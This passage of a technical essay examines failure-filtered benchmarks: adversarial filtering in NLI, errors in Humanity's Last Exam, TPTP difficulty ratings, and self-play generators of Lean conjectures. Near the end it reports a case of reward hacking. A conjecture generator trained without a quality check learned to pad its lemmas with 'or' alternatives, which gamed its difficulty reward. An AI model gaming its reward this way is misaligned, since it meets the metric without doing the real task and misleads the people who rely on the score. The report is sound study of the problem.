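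The full task also became much harder, with RoBERTa's accuracy falling from 92.6% to 62.6%. The smaller training set explains only a little of this drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random subset of the same size. Human accuracy fell less, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so RoBERTa went from scoring above people to scoring 15 points below them.

Le Bras and colleagues also show that filtering improved training. They compared a model trained on filtered SNLI with one trained on all of SNLI. On HANS, a separate test, the filtered model did better on sentence pairs that share many words but where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Its accuracy was 46.3% rather than 28.2% on one type of pair, and 38.5% rather than 21.7% on another. The two models were about equal on most of the other outside tests. This is good evidence that models had been learning shortcuts from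 many of the removed items, but it doesn't show that the remaining items make a fair test.

An embedding reflects both stylistic clues and whatever RoBERTa has learned about what the sentences mean, and the predictability score doesn't separate the two. One pair that AFLite removed says that a man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand, and then that a man smiles. That pair is easy and contains no trick. One pair it kept describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium, followed by "A man giving a speech". The second sentence is officially labelled as not following from the first, but many readers would disagree. Le Bras and colleagues accept that the method may remove items that are genuinely easy.

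*A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) reports that AFLite removed the WinoGrande problems that more than 75% of the classifiers got right, leaving 12,282. AFLite often removed only one problem of a pair. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) found that slightly more than half of the remaining problems had lost their partner, and with it the protection that pairing provided.

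WinoGrande stayed hard for models longer than SWAG did, but not for very long. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports original scores of 79.1% for the best model and 94% for people. By 2022 the UNICORN system had reached 91.2%, which *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* does not present as evidence of much progress in common-sense reasoning.

### Eighteen adversaries and four datasets

Le Bras and colleagues filtered the training and test data together, which makes it hard to say how much of the effect came from the test items. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered only the test items. They trained the weak classifiers on training examples, then removed the test items that the classifiers predicted easily. They did this with 18 different models as adversaries and tested all 18 on each resulting set.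 They used four datasets: SNLI, the similar but more varied MNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

Filtering with a stronger adversary generally made the tests harder for every model. On the full MNLI test, which has three answer options and a chance score of 33%, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a large version of the language model DeBERTa, no model exceeded 45%. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA were harder for the models before filtering, but most models stayed well above chance on them even after the strongest filter.

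The models' ranking, however, depended heavily on which adversary did the filtering. On MNLI and SNLI, filtering with strong adversaries greatly changed the order. On the other two datasets, strong models still tended to rank above weak ones, but the exact order varied with the adversary. A few of the weakest models scored slightly higher as the adversary got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models answer some items correctly that strong ones miss, or that filtering with weak adversaries leaves items on which weak models' crude rules fail.

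Phang and colleagues offer a less troubling explanation for the unstable rankings. If a filter leaves mostly items that no model can answer, scores approach chance and random variation determines the order. On MNLI, the strongest filter left all 18 models between about 35% and 45%, so neighbours in the ranking were on average 0.6 points apart. If 1,000 items remained, the standard error of each score would be about 1.5 points. Much of the reshuffling could be noise, which a larger test set would reduce.

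Noise can't explain the next result from Phang and colleagues, though. When they ranked each model on the test filtered with the same base model, the general-purpose model that developers train further for a task, the model fell in nearly every case, usually by several places, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. The tested models had been trained separately from the filter, starting from the same base, so the weaknesses that the filter picked up must have come largely from that base. This is prover-specific hardness in another setting, with a whole family of models sharing the weakness.

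The labels of the surviving items were also less certain. Five people had labelled each SNLI and MNLI test item, and the majority label counted as correct. These annotators had disagreed more often about the items left by stronger adversaries, and had mostly agreed on the items removed in the first round. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the disputed items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They note that such items can still be useful if a test asks models to predict how people's answers divide, but ordinary accuracy measures only agreement with the majority label.

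A varied group of adversaries might reduce the penalty on any one model family. It wouldn't reduce the share of disputed items, because filtering against each adversary raised that share. Panels of provers have the same limitation with false statements, which no member can prove.

### When people write the questions to fool a model

Adversarial filtering selects from existing items. Another approach is to have people try to write questions that a model gets wrong, showing them its answers as they write. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), or ANLI, did this with the same kind of sentence pairs as SNLI. It had three rounds, and after each one the researchers trained a new model and set aside a new test set.

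Phang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on ANLI with their 18 models, trained only on SNLI and MNLI. About half the models scored at chance on the first round. On the second and third rounds, only the largest DeBERTa models did clearly better than chance. RoBERTa-Large, the base model of the adversary in both rounds, scored well below chance. A model that lacked the skill would score about 33%, so a much lower score is a sign that the writers had collected examples that this model in particular gets wrong.

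The pattern was similar on AdversarialQA, a reading test whose questions people wrote to fool three models. Questions written against stronger adversaries were harder for all the models, and there was some sign that the adversary itself did even worse. Only two of the 18 models had served as adversaries for these datasets, so Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. In a 2022 version of the study, they added a third method, which alters existing items to fool a model, and reached the same overall conclusions.

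### The skills that a filter removes

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to adversarial filtering because it can remove whole skills from a test. A reading test should cover all the skills that reading needs, but the filter removes the items that the adversary model can do. A later model can then lack one of the removed skills without scoring lower.

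Filtering a test against one model, the adversary, can reward other models that are, in Bowman and Dahl's words, "different without being better". Suppose the adversary gets 100 of 1,000 items wrong, and the filter keeps only those 100. A new model also gets 100 of the 1,000 wrong, but shares only 40 of the adversary's mistakes. Both models score 90% on the full test. On the filtered test, the adversary scores zero and the new model scores 60%, because the filter removed the other 60 items the new model gets wrong. Bowman and Dahl worry that researchers could exploit this by training new models on different data from the adversary's, so that their mistakes overlap less. They also point out that any model that makes some errors would do terribly on a test made up only of the items it gets wrong.

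They accept that tests need to be harder. Showing that a model has improved from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as showing an improvement from 80% to 81%. But they would make tests harder by designing better questions and labeling them more carefully, rather than by keeping the items a model fails.

Supporters of adversarial methods reply that a test should be temporary. *WinoGrande* called for datasets that change along with the models. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers and colleagues proposed that once a model solves the test, researchers should build another in the same format with the best generator and adversary then available, and consider the task itself solved only when they can no longer build such a test. *Dynabench* (2021) applied the idea on a public platform where people write questions meant to fool current models over repeated rounds.

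New rounds keep a test from going out of date and discourage researchers from tuning their models to one fixed set. They don't restore the missing skills, because each new set leaves out what the latest adversary can already do. An unfiltered test alongside the filtered one would cover those skills. Bowman and Dahl propose something close to this, combining regular tests on an ordinary benchmark with occasional competitions. In a competition, people would try to write valid questions that defeat each of several systems, and the best system would be the hardest to defeat. No single model would determine the questions for all the others.

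### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known recent test built this way is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Its organisers accepted only questions that the leading models had failed. When the exam appeared in early 2025, the best models scored below 10%. By early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 40% on the text-only questions.

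In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions with experts and language models. They approved 668 as released, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. Many repairs changed only the explanation that came with the answer, so the nearly three quarters of questions not approved as released were not all wrong. They then compared scores on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. In the table, "repaired questions" are those where the question itself or its official answer changed.

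| Model | All questions, as released | All questions, after repairs | Repaired questions, as released | Repaired questions, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
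| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The table also allows an estimate of the share of text-only questions that had a serious fault in the question or the official answer. If scores on the other questions didn't change, this share equals the gain on all questions divided by the gain on the repaired ones. It is about 26% for five of the seven models, and 24% and 29% for the other two.

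After the repairs, every model scored at least as well on these questions as on the whole exam, and most scored clearly better. The filter may well explain this. It keeps easy questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

One of the repaired questions concerns speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A draft model proposes each word, and the main model accepts it with a probability equal to the smaller of 1 and the ratio of the two models' probabilities for that word. The question was what the expected acceptance rate is when the same model is used for both. The ratio is then always 1, so the answer is 1. The official answer was "less than 1", because of tiny rounding differences in computer hardware. Any model that gave the obvious answer, 1, would have been marked wrong, which would have counted toward including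 the question in the exam.

Scores on the repaired questions may also be high because the new answers lean towards the answers models tend to produce. Zhai and colleagues used language models to flag suspicious questions and suggest some of the repairs, though experts made the final decisions.

Other audits also found many errors. Zhai and colleagues cite a July 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions closely and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, the official answer to a question on metal fatigue assumes a maximum of ten million load cycles, but one million is an equally standard choice.

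These faults lowered every model's score but didn't change the order of the seven models, apart from separating two that had been tied. They therefore matter little for ranking models, but they make models look further from expert knowledge than they are, because 8 to 12 points of the apparent shortfall came from errors in the exam.

### What carries over to formal statements

The best argument for adversarial filtering in language doesn't apply to Lean. Zellers and Le Bras wanted to remove questions that models answered correctly for bad reasons, such as the style of an ending. In Lean, stylistic cues can't produce a proof that the kernel accepts. The closest thing to a shortcut is a defective statement with contradictory hypotheses.

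Bowman and Dahl's objection is stronger in Lean. The model may have been using a trick on an item that AFLite removes from SNLI, in which case the test loses nothing of value, whereas a failure filter removes a sound formal statement only if the prover has actually proved it. If the filter provers are good at inequalities, for example, the pool will contain few of them, and a later prover that is bad at inequalities will lose few points.

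Lean statements also have no answer options, so a filter removes one only when a prover finds a proof, not because of a lucky guess. On four-option questions, a model that knows nothing gets about a quarter right, and a filter discards those questions regardless of their difficulty. But prover rankings on a very hard pool can be noisy. If one prover solves 20 of 1,000 statements and another solves 30, the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

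The extra penalty for models that share the adversary's base probably applies to Lean provers too, because many of them start from the same few language models. If a builder filters problems with one prover and compares others on the problems that remain, provers with the same base model as the filter are likely to look worse than they are. Nobody seems to have run an experiment like Phang's on Lean provers, although it would be fairly simple to filter the same candidate problems with each of several provers and see how the ranking changes.

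SWAG's problem with its generator also has a counterpart in formal mathematics. Recognising machine-written text doesn't help a Lean prover, but a generator can produce many nearly identical statements. LeanConjecturer, for instance, produced hundreds of variations on a single theorem. If many variations survive because the filter prover lacks one lemma, a prover that finds the lemma may solve dozens of them, and its score would rise sharply.

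Disputed labels and wrong official answers correspond to misformalised statements in Lean. Lean has the advantage that a refutation proves a statement false, whereas checking cannot settle whether speaking at a podium counts as giving a speech. Zhai's team had to leave 28% of the exam undecided. Natural-language questions are easier to repair, though. When only the official answer was wrong, a builder can correct it and regrade the old responses, but a repaired Lean statement is a new problem that the provers have to attempt from scratch.

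Language benchmarks can also be checked cheaply by having ordinary people take the test. When people scored only 60% on the video-caption part of HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues knew that many of the questions were bad and could fix them before release. Lean benchmarks lack this check because crowd workers can't prove lemmas about topological spaces. The nearest equivalent is an expert audit like the one of MathlibLemma, which few benchmark builders will pay for.

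## Difficulty ratings in classical automated theorem proving

Researchers built provers that search for proofs using fixed logical rules, such as the resolution rule in the pigeon example, long before language models wrote proofs. Since the 1990s, they have recorded which problems these classical provers fail on, so we can look up what happened to those problems later. The record is useful here because people had already proved many of the problems, so few of the failures are due to false statements.

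### The TPTP library and its ratings

The main record is TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), a public library that first appeared in November 1993. Version 9.2.0 had 26,264 problems from 57 fields, including group theory, geometry, software verification and logic puzzles. The current version, 10.0.0, dates from 8 November 2026. A typical problem consists of axioms and a conjecture that the prover has to derive from them.

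Each problem has a difficulty rating from 0.00 to 1.00. To calculate it, the maintainers run each available prover on every problem it can handle, with a limit of 300 seconds of processor time. Within each class of similar problems, they drop any prover if another one solves all the same problems and at least one more. A problem's rating is the share of the remaining provers that fail on it.

Suppose there are four provers. P solves problems 1, 2 and 3, Q solves 1 and 2, R solves 1, 2 and 4, and S solves 1, 3 and 4. P solves everything Q does, plus problem 3, so the ratings depend only on P, R and S. The last column shows the ratings after adding a new prover, T, which solves only problems 1 and 5.

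| Problem | Solved by | Rating | Rating once T arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P, Q, R, S | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | P, Q, R | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | P, S | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | R, S | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 | nobody | 1.00 | 0.75 |

If Q had stayed in, problem 4 would have had a rating of 0.50 at the start, because Q fails on it too. Dropping Q keeps a weak prover, or an old version of a strong one, from making problems look harder. Dropping it doesn't change which problems are rated 1.00, since P solves everything that Q does. A rating of 1.00 therefore means that every available prover failed. A failure filter with a panel of provers applies the same rule.

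Adding T makes problems 2, 3 and 4 look harder, although neither the problems nor the older provers have changed. T is a weak prover, but it stays in the calculation because no other prover solves problem 5, and its failures on other problems then count towards their ratings. Ratings often change for reasons like this. The release notes in *The TPTP Problem Library, Release v9.3.0* (Sutcliffe, 2026) list 16,289 changed ratings, about 60% of the library.

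The TPTP technical manual gives the full rating history of a group theory problem about semigroups, which are sets with an associative multiplication. A left zero is an element z such that z·x = z for every x. The problem is to show that if a map φ respects multiplication and reaches every element of a second semigroup, it sends a left zero to a left zero. The proof takes one line. Any element y of the second semigroup equals φ(x) for some x, so φ(z)·y = φ(z)·φ(x) = φ(z·x) = φ(z). The problem's rating started at 0.00 and reached 0.50 in version 5.3.0, meaning that half of the provers that counted toward the rating failed to solve it. The rating fell to 0.10 by version 7.3.0 and was back up to 0.22 in version 7.5.0.

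### How the annual competition chooses problems

Classical provers compete every year in the CADE ATP System Competition (CASC), where 23 systems took part in Lisbon in July 2026. To choose the problems, the organisers start from those rated between 0.21 and 0.99 (Sutcliffe, 2026, *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*). Most systems would solve the problems below that range, and probably none would solve those rated 1.00, so neither group would help to rank the systems.

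A failure filter built from the same provers would keep exactly the problems that CASC excludes at the top of the difficulty scale. CASC ranks existing systems, and a problem they all fail gives them all the same score. People build failure-filtered pools to test future systems. CASC's rule has the useful side effect that at least one prover has already solved each eligible problem, which a failure filter does not guarantee. Developers can submit a new system before the competition, and if it solves a problem rated 1.00, the rating drops and the problem becomes eligible.

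CASC also excludes problems that TPTP labels "biased", meaning that someone designed them to be suited or ill-suited to a particular prover, set of inference rules or search strategy. If someone added the clause version of the pigeonhole principle to defeat resolution provers, it would count as biased. A failure filter produces a similar result by collecting problems that happen to be ill-suited to the filter provers. If TPTP's label covered selection as well as design, it would apply to the whole filtered pool whenever someone used the pool to compare the filter provers with others.

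Three other rules deal with problems that a Lean pool can have too:

- The organisers favour problems that are new to the library until these fill half of a category or run out, and then pick at random from old and new ones. They publish the new problems only after the competition has started. This limits how much developers can tune a system to known problems.
- The organisers shuffle the formulas and randomly turn equations around, so that no prover gains or loses from the way a problem happens to be written.
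- They cap the number of near-identical problems. If a category has 100 places and there are four large groups of very similar problems, each group can fill at most 20. A generated Lean pool needs a cap like this even more, because a generator can turn one theorem into hundreds of variations.

### What happened to the unsolved problems

TPTP's records from November 2015 to June 2023 cover 25,325 problems that are comparable across versions. Provers had failed on 5,563 of these when the problems entered the library. By 2023, later provers had solved 1,009 of them, or 18%.

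Some problems that provers had once solved later counted as unsolved. The provers of 2015 solved 19,762 of the 25,325 problems and those of 2023 solved 20,227, a net gain of 465. Since 1,009 problems were solved for the first time in that period, 544 previously solved problems must have counted as unsolved in 2023. New versions of a prover often fail on some problems that earlier versions solved, even as they solve others. In one class, 23 problems about equations went unsolved for two releases and were then solved again. In another, the number of solved problems dropped when results for an older prover, Prover9, went missing, because Prover9 had solved some that no other prover could. A failure filter that uses only this year's provers would keep problems like these, even though a program has already proved them.

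The Robbins problem is the best-known example. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebras, the structures that describe how "and", "or" and "not" behave. Two of the equations say that the order and grouping of "or" don't matter. The third is

not(not(not y or x) or not(x or y)) = x

Eminent mathematicians tried and failed to determine whether every Robbins algebra is Boolean. In 1996 EQP, a prover specialised in equations, proved that every one is. The main step took about a week of computing. In 2023 the problem still had a difficulty rating of 1.00, because no general-purpose prover had solved it.

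A week is about 2,000 times TPTP's limit of 300 seconds, but more time rarely helps a given classical prover much. If you sort the problems a prover solves by solving time, the times stay short for most of the list and then climb steeply. Beyond that point, doubling the time adds few solutions, because the number of possible inferences grows much faster than the time available. TPTP's maintainers call this point the prover's Peter Principle Point, after the idea that people get promoted until they reach a job they can't do.

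Changes of method have solved far more problems. In the most widely attempted class, version 4.2 of the prover Vampire used better preprocessing to solve 72 problems that no system had solved before. The prover Satallax solved some large problems after its developers added a procedure for selecting relevant axioms. SnakeForV, a variant of Vampire that chooses its search strategies differently, solved 26 problems in one class for the first time. These improvements in search and bookkeeping suggest that many of the problems had been unsolved for shallow reasons, though we can infer little from them about the 4,554 problems that no prover had solved by 2023.

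Provers don't solve unsolved problems at a steady rate. TPTP's *Progress in ATP* sorts formerly unsolved problems by the version in which they appeared and the version in which a prover first solved them. Of the 914 from version 2 that provers eventually solved, 713 were solved before version 3 and only 17 in versions 6 and 7. Of the 1,032 from version 3, the largest group, 355, was solved two major versions later. This would make sense if many of the problems required one particular improvement in provers. The counts leave out problems that remain unsolved, so they can't be used to calculate the share that provers eventually solve.

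### Failures that nobody observed

The maintainers can't run every past prover on each problem added to the library. For the comparison between 2015 and 2023, they assumed that if current provers failed on a new problem, older ones would have failed too. They therefore gave each of 1,854 problems a rating of 1.00 in every version before the one in which it appeared.

If no prover can solve a problem when it joins a library, it is reasonable to assume that its rating would also have been 1.00 in earlier years, but this assumption can overstate progress. Suppose a library has 100 problems with an average rating of 0.40 in both 2015 and 2023. In 2020 it gains 50 problems that no prover can solve, and by 2023 their average rating has dropped to 0.90. If we backdate their initial ratings of 1.00 to 2015, the library's average falls from 0.60 in 2015 to 0.57 in 2023. This looks like progress since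 2015, although the average for the original 100 problems did not change. Ratings that start at 1.00 cannot rise, so backdating them can only bias the trend toward progress.

Some of the backdated failures may also be wrong, because an older prover can solve problems that newer ones miss, as the Prover9 case shows. The same applies to a Lean pool. If the provers of 2026 fail on a statement, those of 2024 probably would have failed too, but giving them a score of zero on a chart without running them is an assumption.

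### Changing one setting in one prover

One can find out why a prover fails by changing a single part of it and seeing which problems it then solves. Reger, Suda and colleagues did this with Vampire in *Selecting the Selection* (2016). Vampire combines clauses, as in the pigeon example, and a selection rule determines which of a clause's alternatives it may use at each step. A good rule keeps the number of new clauses down.

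Reger and colleagues tested 23 selection rules in Vampire, keeping the other settings fixed. They gave it ten seconds per problem with each rule on 11,107 problems from TPTP, a set that excluded trivial problems and a type for which the rule makes no difference. Vampire solved 5,908 problems with at least one rule but only 1,952 with every rule, so success on the other two thirds depended on this one setting.

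Of the solved problems, 5,621 required deriving a contradiction, which is how Vampire proves a theorem. The best rule solved 4,718 of these. A failure filter that ran Vampire with only that rule would have kept 903 problems that Vampire can solve in ten seconds with a different rule. Even the worst rule solved 2,532, including five that no other rule solved.

The best rule estimates how many new clauses each alternative would produce and selects the one that produces fewest. It is an incomplete rule, meaning that it can miss a proof no matter how long the prover runs. Reger and colleagues show how this can happen with four clauses:

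1. "P or Q"
2. "P or not Q"
3. "not P or Q"
4. "not P or not Q"

These clauses contradict each other. If P is true, clauses 3 and 4 require Q to be both true and false, and if P is false, clauses 1 and 2 do the same. But suppose the rule lets the prover use only Q in clause 1, P in clause 2, "not P" in clause 3 and "not Q" in clause 4. Clauses 1 and 4 then give "P or not P", clauses 2 and 3 give "Q or not Q", and no other combination is allowed. Both results are always true, so they don't help the prover derive the contradiction, and it will fail however many attempts it gets.

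Reger and colleagues compared a complete rule with its incomplete version in six cases, and the incomplete version solved more problems in four of them. The incomplete versions excluded some proofs, but this kept the search small enough to find many others.

Only 31 of the 5,908 solved problems have a rating of 1.00, compared with thousands of unsolved problems in the library, and the version of Vampire in the experiment might have solved some of the 31 with any rule. A much larger search over random combinations of Vampire's settings, which used more than 160 years of processor time, gives stronger evidence. It found 278 problems that Vampire solved only with rules that count new clauses in this way. No other prover had solved 216 of them when that version of TPTP came out.

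### A different kind of prover on the Mizar library

In *Solving Hard Mizar Problems with Instantiation and Strategy Invention*, Jakubův, Janota and Urban (2024) used a new type of prover on a large set of problems that earlier provers had failed to solve. Mizar is a proof assistant with one of the oldest libraries of formal mathematics. Researchers have translated 57,880 of its theorems and lemmas into problems for classical provers. Earlier experiments, which relied mainly on Vampire and the similar prover E, had solved 43,717 and left 14,163 unsolved. The unsolved problems were in effect a failure-filtered pool, but each had a Mizar proof written by people, so all of them were true, barring translation errors.

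Vampire and E mostly combine general statements, whereas cvc5, the prover that Jakubův and colleagues used, substitutes specific terms into them. From a claim about every x, it derives the same claim about terms such as c or f(c), and checks whether the specific claims it has collected contradict each other. If they don't, it substitutes more terms and checks again.

With several changes to its settings and inputs, cvc5 solved 3,021 of the 14,163 problems, or 21.3%. Strategies that its developers had already prepared for CASC were enough for 1,534. Jakubův and colleagues credit the other 1,487 to three changes:

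- New strategies. A program called Grackle searched for better combinations of cvc5's settings. It took the problems on which a strategy did best, tuned the strategy further on those, and repeated this with the results. Three runs of a week each produced 143 new strategies.
- A different translation into clauses. cvc5 normally converts each problem into clauses itself. When E did the conversion first, single strategies solved slightly fewer problems, but they solved different ones. On a wider set of 16,861 hard problems, this raised the total from 5,035 to 5,404.
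- A different choice of premises. Machine-learning models picked which library facts to give the prover, and sometimes chose facts that the human proof had not used.

Even a problem that needed both a new strategy and the different translation may involve little mathematical depth. One such problem concerns the remainder when n is divided by 2, which runs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the remainder when n + 1 is divided by 2, which runs 1, 0, 1, 0. The claim is that neither sequence eventually stays below a constant multiple of the other. At every even n the first is 0 and the second is 1, and at every odd n the values are swapped, so no constant works in either direction. The Mizar proof takes 122 lines, and only one of the strategies solved the problem, in 62 seconds.

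Kuratowski proved that if you start with any set in a topological space and keep taking closures and complements, you get at most 14 different sets. The Mizar version of the problem lists the 14 sets, and the task is to prove that the closure and complement of each one are also on the list. Many of cvc5's strategies solved it. Jakubův and colleagues think the mix of equations and a 14-way case split had stopped the earlier provers. Finding the 14 sets takes some insight, but the problem statement supplies them.

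The Mizar proofs of the newly solved problems average 41 lines, so they are not short. But most of the runs made the task easier by giving the prover only a small set of premises that earlier work had found useful for the proof. Someone proving a theorem in practice has to find those premises in the library. Another 11,142 problems remained unsolved. Some of these may be deep, but the experiment can't show how many.

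How much extra time helps depends on the prover. When Jakubův and colleagues raised the time limit from 60 to 600 seconds, E solved 11% more problems, but cvc5 solved almost 50% more. A benchmark builder can't assume that more time wouldn't help a failed prover without testing that prover with a longer time limit.

### What this suggests about Lean provers

Results from classical provers support one of the main worries about filtered Lean pools. When a group of strong provers all fail on a set of true statements, a prover that works differently can solve a sizeable share of them, and the solved ones can be quite shallow. But the figures of 18% and 21% don't apply to Lean, because provers built on language models differ from classical ones in several ways.

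Luck affects classical provers and language models differently. Unlike a language model, a classical prover mostly repeats the same search when rerun on the same file. Its luck comes from how someone wrote the problem and chose the settings, so detecting it requires shuffling the formulas or changing the settings. Lean provers may need both reruns and changes of this kind, since the specialised ones described earlier recovered few of their failures with more attempts, yet rewording a problem sometimes changed the outcome.

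Panels of Lean provers are probably also less varied than classical ones. Vampire and cvc5 use different methods, whereas many Lean provers start from the same few language models. Classical provers can share weaknesses too. In 2023 the latest versions of Vampire, SnakeForV and another prover, iProver, all did worse on one class of problems, possibly because all three used the same program to translate problems into clauses. If Lean provers have more in common than that, a filtered Lean pool could contain more prover-specific hardness than the Mizar failures did.

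A language model trained on a great deal of mathematics can recall theorems not listed among the premises and propose intermediate steps, while a classical prover has to work from the axioms in the file. Failure by a strong language model with library search is therefore somewhat better evidence than failure by a classical prover that a proof needs an unusual idea. This applies much less to a low-compute filter prover with a tight limit on attempts and no search tools.

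The comparison is weakest on whether the problem statements are true, because machine-written Lean statements have had none of the scrutiny given to Mizar and TPTP problems. Every unsolved Mizar problem had a human-written, machine-checked proof, and most TPTP problems come from publications, existing collections or users. Even so, Sutcliffe's notes for TPTP version 9.3.0 list 159 bug fixes, although researchers have used the library for more than thirty years.

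## Generators trained to produce problems that provers fail

A failure filter can only select from the statements the generator writes. Some developers also train the generator on the prover's results, so that it writes more statements that are hard for the prover. Suppose 1% of a generator's statements have some feature that always defeats the filter prover, which proves 90% of the others. Filtering raises the share of statements with that feature to 9%, and generating more statements doesn't change that share. If the developers instead train the generator each round to imitate the statements the filter kept, then filter its new output, the share rises to 50% in the second round, 91% in the third and 99% in the fourth.

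Training a generator to produce problems that a prover fails rewards whatever makes the prover fail, which need not have anything to do with mathematical depth. False statements would work best, because the prover can never prove them. Developers therefore reward the generator only for statements that the prover proves at least once. This excludes false statements, but generators have still tended to drift towards true but needlessly complicated ones.

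### From Minimo to the Self-play Theorem Prover

Developers call this method self-play and usually call the generator a conjecturer. In 2024 Gabriel Poesia and colleagues built an early example, Minimo, which started with only axioms and learned to propose and prove conjectures. Chen and Li (2026) write in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that its conjectures became longer and more complicated rather than deeper. This drift doesn't need a long run to appear, since Minimo trained for only five rounds, according to Dong and Ma (2025) in *STP*.

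Dong and Ma's own system, the Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), uses one language model as both conjecturer and prover. Its main source of problems is LeanWorkbook, a set of about 89,000 statements that came from automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text and have no proofs. Each round has four steps:

1. As conjecturer, the model sees a statement it has already proved, the proof, and usually a lemma that the proof uses. It writes a new, related statement.
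2. As prover, it makes 32 attempts at each new conjecture and at each LeanWorkbook statement that it hasn't yet proved.
3. Lean checks the proofs. The prover trains on the correct ones, except for statements that it proved in half or more of its attempts.
4. The conjecturer trains on the conjectures that the prover proved in one to eight of the 32 attempts, provided that the proof uses the lemma from step 1.

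Step 4 defines "barely provable" as a success rate above zero and no higher than a quarter. A statement can meet this condition just by being cluttered. To show the model's output format, Dong and Ma print a conjecture about positive numbers a, b and c that add up to 1. It claims that a/a² + b/b² + c/c² and 1/(a + b + c)² + 1/(b + c + a)² + 1/(c + a + b)² are both at least 3/4. The first sum simplifies to 1/a + 1/b + 1/c, which is at least 9 under these assumptions, and the second always equals 3.

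To discourage such statements, STP divides the length of the shortest proof it found by the length of the statement, and drops the conjectures in the lowest fifth, which are long statements with short proofs. The test is crude, because a statement passes if its proof is a long routine calculation. STP also drops one fifth of every batch, even if most of the batch is cluttered.

The conjectures also became less varied. In early experiments most involved algebraic manipulation, even when some of the seed statements came from number theory, partly because LeanWorkbook contains many inequalities. Dong and Ma responded by giving more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved LeanWorkbook statements and by limiting how often any one lemma appears in the prompts. Onda and colleagues still list this narrowing among STP's weaknesses.

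After 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier system. The conjectures were clearly useful for training, but some were odd as theorems. One of the three examples that Dong and Ma selected states that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1, although the statement it was generated from already implies that the remainder is 0. They call the conjecture "somewhat unusual" and think it unlikely to appear in any dataset, but suggest that it may help the model connect algebra with number theory.

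### A generator that learned to clutter its conclusions

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied a much longer run. The goal was to solve as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 Lean problems, ranging from school to undergraduate level. The method, Self-Guided Self-Play, uses three copies of the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. For each unsolved target problem, the Conjecturer writes a simpler lemma that might help. The Solver makes eight attempts at every target and every lemma. The Guide scores how relevant each lemma is to its target and how cleanly it is stated.

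The Conjecturer's reward is the product of two numbers. One is 1 minus the Solver's success rate on the lemma, so a lemma that the Solver proves once in eight attempts earns 7/8. This number is zero if the Solver never succeeds, or if the lemma is among the easiest 30% of the batch. The other is the Guide's score, which combines three ratings:

- relevance to the target, from 0 to 5;
- up to two more points for a simple conclusion;
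- one more point if the lemma has no unnecessary hypotheses.

A very relevant and clean lemma scores 8. If the Guide rates the conclusion as highly complex, for example because it joins several unrelated claims with "or", the lemma scores 0 regardless of its relevance.

Bailey and colleagues also ran the system without the Guide's score. After about four million attempted proofs, the Conjecturer began to produce many more lemmas that the Solver could prove, but the lemmas' conclusions had become long lists of alternatives. Fewer than 10% of the target problems have an "or" in the conclusion. Among the lemmas, the share rose to over 80% or nearly 100% (the paper gives both figures), and the conclusions became almost ten times as long as the targets'. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to the targets' level.

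Bailey and colleagues compare lemmas that the two versions wrote for the same target, a problem about side lengths. By round 195, the version with the Guide had written a lemma that assumes the sides are in order of size, which a proof by cases needs. The version without the Guide had written a convoluted statement with several alternatives. An invented example is "in any triangle with sides a, b and c, either a² = b + 7, or c < a + b, or a + c = 2b." The middle alternative holds for every triangle, so a prover that picks it has a trivial proof.

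Such statements could earn a high reward because adding an alternative to a provable lemma leaves it provable but gives the Solver another way to go wrong. If a lemma has eight alternatives, only one of them is provable, and the Solver picks one at random, it will succeed in one attempt out of eight on average. That success rate earns 7/8, the most that any lemma can earn for difficulty.

### How much the Guide helped

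The baseline for comparison was ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the Solver trains only on its own correct proofs of the target problems. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run to estimate its ceiling, the share of targets that it would eventually solve. The ceiling for the full method was 7% higher than for the baseline. They also tested three reduced versions:

| Version | What the Conjecturer's training rewards | Result |
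|---|---|---|
| Full method | Difficulty and the Guide's score | Ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Difficulty only | Ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen Conjecturer | Nothing, because it doesn't train | Better than the baseline, worse than the two versions above |
| No target shown | Difficulty only | No better than the baseline |

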